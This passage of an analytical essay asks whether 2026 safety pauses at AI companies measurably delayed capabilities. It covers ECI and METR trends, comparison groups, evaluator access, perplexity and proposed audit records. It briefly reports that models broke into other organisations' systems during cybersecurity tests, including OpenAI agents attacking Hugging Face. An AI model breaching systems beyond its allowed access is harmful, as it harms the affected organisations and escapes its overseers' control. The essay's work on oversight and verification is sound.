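| Anthropic, some newer models, autumn 2026 | General release | Until classifiers improve | Management's discretion | None known |
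| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Management's discretion | None that clearly applied |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Two weeks per model | Management's discretion | A new rule, outside the stop clauses |

The record contains eleven halts or delays, excluding Opus 4, where nothing stopped. One of them, the partial pause of work on Astra, can be traced with reasonable confidence to a written stop clause. The hold on OpenAI's largest run might be a second, because it overlapped with the company's preparations for a model it thought could be at the Critical level. Incidents were the main trigger in four cases, including that hold, and management's discretion was the main trigger in six.

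Companies seem to need a stronger reason to interrupt training than to postpone a release. Every halt to ongoing training in the table, including the Astra pause, came within weeks of an incident. Of the six discretionary decisions, four concerned releases. The other two, both at Anthropic, delayed the start of a run and restricted the use of new models in research. This pattern makes sense if stopping work in progress costs more than delaying a release, but there are few cases, and all the training halts were at just two companies.

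Outside pressure isn't the main trigger for any delay in the table, though it may have contributed to the August pauses. The employees' open letter on pacing had come out that summer, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. It quotes Roon, a popular commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, asking, "Pacing the frontier success story?"

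Roon gave the letter credit, but in the same post urged companies to act "proactively" next time, before any "absurd loss of control events", which implies that they had waited for an accident. The letter may have made it easier for managers to announce a pause, or persuaded them to make it longer. Even without it, the companies probably wouldn't have carried on as normal after finding that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

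Safety frameworks may also have contributed to the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and Anthropic's models got into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of the tests that frameworks call for give a model hacking tasks and many hours to attempt them. If a framework led a company to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and the test went wrong, the framework unintentionally helped cause the pause that followed. But both companies had commercial reasons to find out how well their models could hack, so they might have run the tests anyway.

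## Whether a slowdown could be detected

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. To check that, an analyst would have to estimate when those capabilities would otherwise have arrived, using the earlier trend in capabilities, the progress of companies that didn't halt, or Anthropic's own plans. These methods work better for long delays than for short ones, and most recorded halts have been short.

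### Looking for a shortfall in the trend

The simplest approach is to extend the trend from before the halt as the default path and measure how far actual capabilities fall below it. This needs a measure that stays comparable for years, which most benchmarks don't. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon master each test, and scores on its harder replacement can't be compared with scores on the old one.

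Two measures partly solve this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. METR's time horizon puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, based on how long they take humans to complete.

Epoch AI has estimated that the best ECI score rises by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52). In METR's January 2026 figures, the time horizon doubles every 131 days on the trend since 2023 and every 89 days on the trend since 2024. A six-week delay would make the horizon shorter by a factor of about 1.25 (2^(42/131)) on the slower trend, or about 1.4 (2^(42/89)) on the faster one.

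These effects are small compared with everything else that moves the two measures. The table uses the same growth rates to convert some of those other movements into time.

| What moves the measure | Size | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI revises a model's score by one point | 1 point | 24 days |
| An analyst extends the ECI trend for a year at 14 points instead of 15 | 1 point | About 25 days |
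| METR corrects its method, as it did in March 2026 | Up to 20 percent off recent horizons | 29 to 42 days |
| The true horizon lies elsewhere in METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | A factor of more than 4 | 6 to 9 months |
| One unusually strong model comes out | More than eight months of progress in two | More than 6 months |

Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in. It gave OpenAI's o1 a score of 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one, a difference equal to about ten days of progress. It has also published both growth rates in the second row.

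The interval for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's older set of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a central estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and an upper limit of over 20 hours. METR thought the upper limit was probably noise from limited data. The central estimate is the length of tasks the model completes half the time. At 80 percent reliability, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. An analyst could find rapid progress or almost none in the same model, depending on the reliability level they chose.

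The strong model in the last row is Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculates from the model's ECI score that its improvement over its predecessor, released two months earlier, was equivalent to about 2.9 doublings of the time horizon. A six-week delay just before such a jump would be undetectable. METR can't confirm the size of the jump with its own tasks because it considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

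The delay may also be much shorter than the halt. In Gan's scenario, a six-week halt leads to a 15-day delay at the end of the period, or about 0.6 ECI points. Lifland's delay of two or three days is equivalent to about 0.1 points.

Averaging over many models would help, but it would take a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that record scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of two points. To distinguish a 1.7-point shift from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors, an analyst would need about 11 records from before the halt and 11 from after it. If a new record came every two months, collecting the later 11 would take nearly two years, and by then the company might have caught up or halted again.

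### What an on-trend index shows

Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026. With a trend of 15 points a year, the expected score by then was about 166, so the frontier was roughly three weeks ahead of trend after a summer of pauses.

That result makes a long frontier delay by early September unlikely, unless faster progress hid it. But it is weak evidence about the effects of the pauses. OpenAI presumably did most of Astra's training before August, so that month's halts would mainly affect later models. OpenAI's broadest pause began after Astra came out. The best score also reflects only the leading company's progress, so a delay at Anthropic would not change it while OpenAI held the record.

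A bigger problem is that the default path may have become steeper. The most detailed outside study of this, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had lost six weeks to halts during that year, the ratio without the halts would have been about 2.1. If it had lost 16 weeks, the ratio would have been about 2.7, still inside the interval.

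The result also depends on how it is calculated. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

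These differences are large enough to change whether Astra counts as early or late. If the default path had been 1.4 times as steep from October 2025, a model released on Astra's date should have scored nearly 172, and Astra would have been about 11 weeks late instead of three weeks early. Nobody has shown that this steeper path is the right one for the ECI, but depending on the path assumed, the same score is consistent with no delay or with a substantial one.

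Outsiders also lack some of the data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had otherwise stayed the same. Recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, which he thinks makes that argument untenable.

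Even the choice of index can matter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (where a model works through many steps on its own), while progress in mathematics affects Epoch AI's more at the high end. If so, a halt that mainly affected training for agentic work could lower Anthropic's index and barely change Epoch AI's.

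### Comparing companies

When economists don't know what would have happened without a policy, they often use a comparison group. They measure how much the companies with a policy changed after adopting it, then subtract the change at companies without one. If progress at the first group slowed from 15 points a year to 12, and progress at the second slowed from 15 to 14, they would attribute two of the three lost points to the policy. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and that the policy didn't affect the comparison group.

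A study of the American chemical industry shows what this method can find. The industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, a few years after the Bhopal disaster, and required members to follow codes for safer and cleaner operation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared the toxic emissions of members with those of chemical companies outside the programme. Members had improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties for companies that join and then do little.

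King and Lenox had advantages that nobody studying AI companies has. There were many chemical companies, and plenty of them had not joined Responsible Care. American law had also required plants to report their toxic releases each year since 1987, so there were figures from before the programme began. Even so, King and Lenox could only measure how members did relative to non-members. If Responsible Care had led the whole industry to clean up, this comparison would have missed that effect.

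Stelling and colleagues found only twelve AI companies with safety frameworks, and hardly any company near the frontier lacks one. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so a comparison group without frameworks is unlikely to appear. An analyst could compare strict frameworks with lax ones instead, but the results would be misleading. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve, and METR estimates a larger speedup for Anthropic than for all developers together. This gap is more likely due to other differences between Anthropic and its rivals, such as how much it uses AI in its own research, than to the strictness of its framework.

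Comparing the same companies before and after they adopted a framework gives an equally odd result. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their first frameworks in the preceding seven months. But companies also began training reasoning models that year, which is a much better explanation for the faster growth.

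Self-selection also biases the comparison, because managers who write strict policies would probably be more cautious than others even without them. The companies also affect one another. If a six-week delay at the leader causes a three-week delay at a rival that copies its work, the difference between them is three weeks, half the leader's true delay. If the rival instead speeds up and finishes two weeks early, the difference is eight weeks.

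Comparing decisions within one company would avoid some of these problems. If its managers usually halted work when a test result was just over a threshold and usually continued when it was just under, the written rule would probably be the reason for the halts, since the danger would be nearly the same in both cases. This comparison would require dozens of decisions and a precise threshold. So far, OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is the only halt with a reasonably clear link to a written clause.

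### The company's own calendar

A company's plans are the most direct evidence of what it would have done, but the company writes those plans itself. Buyers of carbon offsets have the same problem. Paying a landowner not to cut down a forest reduces emissions only if the landowner would otherwise have cut it down. Specialists call such a reduction "additional". The seller knows much more than the buyer about what would have happened, and earns more by claiming that the forest would have been cut down.

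Tech Trenches makes this kind of objection to Anthropic's postponed training run. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. If the run would not have been ready until mid-December, moving it to January delayed it by two or three weeks, not six or more.

Anthropic's prospectus provides some evidence of a slowdown. It mentions a delay of "more than a month", and because a false statement in it would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But "more than a month" is vague, and the filing is not meant as a timetable. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the filing also states that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

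Legal liability can make a company's statements more credible, but it can also lead the company to say less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is in a quiet period until 14 December, following its share sale, and that if it publishes a number that wasn't in the prospectus, investors could challenge every choice behind it. He thinks this could make it hard for Anthropic to release technical measurements before then.

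Other company records have weaknesses of their own:

- **Release intervals** are public, but they lag behind training and include time spent on safeguards. Anthropic kept releasing models while its next pretraining run was slipping, and any gap caused by the postponement would appear months after January.
- **Shares of compute** would show whether spare chips went to safety, customers or other capability research. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could get an outside customer to generate training data and send it back, so that capability work looked like customer service. It suggests banning such purchases and having auditors check where the compute goes, though it thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.
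- **Staff moves** are easy to count and hard to interpret, because someone who has joined a safety team may still be improving the next model.
- **Usage logs** could show whether Anthropic's researchers observe the 14-day wait. Amodei's essay says an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work. But Tech Trenches points out that it doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or log which jobs used the new model.

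A company could answer much of the objection about dates by filing the planned start and end of every large training run with an auditor each quarter, before it knew which runs it would halt. To reassure the public without revealing its plans, it could publish a hash of the schedule, which would no longer match if anyone later changed a date. The auditor would have to limit each company to one schedule per quarter. Otherwise a company could file several and later reveal the one that made its restraint look greatest.

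A schedule lodged with an auditor can still be too optimistic, by accident or on purpose, so the auditor should compare it with the company's past schedules. If the company's runs usually start three weeks late for ordinary reasons, the auditor should attribute at most three weeks of a six-week delay to safety. The auditor should also have a written copy of the conditions for starting a run. According to UA.News, Amodei has warned that Anthropic will extend its pause if it isn't satisfied with its security work by January. Outsiders couldn't tell such an extension from an ordinary engineering delay unless the standard had been written down beforehand.

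Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A schedule filed in advance would make a pause easier to verify, even if the decision to pause were still ad hoc.

### What evaluators have been allowed to see

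In his September essay, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would look at training pipelines as well as finished models, so they could in principle see when a training run starts. Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have not received all the access that "employee-like" implies.

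METR's assessment, though a separate arrangement, shows what outsiders can learn with good access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on headcount, training compute in many areas, benchmark scores for internal models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

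Someone trying to estimate a delay would want most of the same data. METR was instead estimating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but that also depends on an unobserved default path, here progress without AI. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup, perhaps about 80 percent. Its view of possible bottlenecks also changed several times as it received more detailed information. After eleven weeks of access, METR was still this unsure about an effect that may have nearly doubled the rate of progress, so the effect of a six-week postponement would be very hard to isolate.

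The public can check even less. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

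His argument is reasonable for training methods. It is much weaker for a training run's planned start date, which might interest rivals but wouldn't teach them how to train a better model.

Outsiders with access have already corrected one company statement. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.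 Attributing a delay to a policy requires knowing when the policy's conditions were met, and here a well-informed outsider and the company could reasonably disagree by months about that date.

Asking employees how much time they lost to a halt would be a poor substitute for records. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how the company framed the questions. In the later assessment, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's capabilities were improving about twice as fast. Both could be true, since faster individual work doesn't speed up everything a company does. But the gap suggests that a researcher's sense of lost time would be an unreliable guide to how late the next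 model will be.

### Perplexity

Perplexity, which OpenAI has suggested as a basis for capability thresholds, is closer to pretraining, the activity that Anthropic postponed. Researchers calculate it on text that the model has not seen. Models read text in chunks called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

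log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the scores of several OpenAI models on a dataset drawn from the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

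A series like this could give an analyst a finer trend than the ECI, and it can include models the company has never released. But it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's ECI scores rose by about 24 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone. An analyst who relied only on perplexity would have reported almost no progress when progress was in fact rapid.

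Perplexity could again falsely suggest a slowdown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a minimum that no model can get below, and nobody knows what it is. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach this minimum, even as smaller improvements in perplexity bring larger gains in ability.

He also warns that scores are hard to compare between companies because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. Microsoft got around this by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's dataset, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies happen to divide text into tokens the same way. For companies that don't, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring prediction per byte of text instead of per token. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI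 Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

The comparability problem matters more for frontier delay than for company delay. To estimate how late Anthropic's next model is, an analyst needs only Anthropic's own scores, measured on the same text and with the same tokens every time. Mowshowitz also thinks the path within one family of models matters most at first. Even OpenAI's own scores may not be fully comparable with each other, because the company seems to have changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord has also raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

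OpenAI's curve also improves much faster in 2026, the year of its pauses. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation. Those investments would have produced results at about the same time with or without a safety framework, so a steep curve doesn't rule out a delay.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in a September episode of the podcast ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred talk of pacing to talk of a pause. His claim seems too strong for large differences, since Astra is 41 ECI points above GPT-4 and no plausible revision would reverse their order, but he is close to right about a difference of six weeks.

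### Forecasts made in advance

An analyst who can't extend a trend in a straight line can instead use a forecast made before any halt. Forecasters would estimate when a company would reach a given capability if it continued at full speed. They could allow for faster chips, better methods and help from AI, and nobody could adjust the forecast afterwards to make the delay from a halt look longer or shorter.

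Forecasters' record so far is not good enough to detect short delays. Mowshowitz writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. An analyst who had used those expectations as the baseline would have found Anthropic far ahead of schedule, even if halts had delayed it by weeks. Forecasters also disagree. The AI Futures Project tests its proposals against two baselines, one using Daniel Kokotajlo's median assumptions and one using Lifland's.

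Anthropic's internal forecasts for a future model might be better than outsiders' forecasts, because the people who made them know what the company is about to train. METR has seen at least some of these forecasts, though the public hasn't. Anthropic would give rivals information by publishing them in advance, but an auditor could keep them sealed until the model came out and then publish how far off they were. After several models, everyone would know the usual error and how long a delay would have to be to stand out from it.

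### The records an outsider would need

No single record is enough, but a fairly short list would allow a rough estimate.

| Record | When the company makes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned start and end of each large training run, and the conditions for starting | Every quarter, lodged with an auditor | The default dates |
| Actual start and end of every past run | As they happen | The company's usual slippage |
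| Forecast scores for each new model, assuming no safety halt | Before training starts | The default level of capability |
| Compute used for capability research, safety research and customers | Continuously | What the company did with the spare chips |
| Scores of internal models on tests that don't change, and perplexity on text that doesn't change | Every month | The capability it actually reached |
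| The reason for each halt, who decided on it, and which clause applied, if any | Before the halt takes effect | How much of the delay is due to the framework |

The last record resembles one proposed in *Who Can Say No?*, which asks companies to write down who supplied the evidence for a decision, who challenged it and who made it. An outside supervisor would read the full record and the public would get a summary. A reason for a halt is much less useful if the company writes it down only after the halt has become popular or unpopular. The same paper asks companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it, which would give outsiders figures to track over time without revealing any methods.

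Suppose a company lodges a start date of 10 November for a run but, after a halt, begins it on 5 January, eight weeks late. Its runs usually start two weeks late, so the halt accounts for the other six. The company forecast that the new model would reach a certain score on 1 June, and the model reaches it on 22 June, which suggests that the company made up half of the six weeks. The decision record shows that managers had already decided on a two-week halt before anyone raised the framework, and that they extended it to six weeks because a clause in the framework required it. If each week of the halt contributed equally to the three-week delay, the framework is responsible for two thirds of that delay, or about two weeks.

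That figure needs a wide margin of error. If the company's past forecasts were typically wrong by four weeks in either direction, an apparent three-week delay could easily be forecasting error. The auditor should publish the estimate with its range, and can do so without publishing the underlying scores or methods. Estimating the frontier delay would require the same records from every rival close enough to have got there first.
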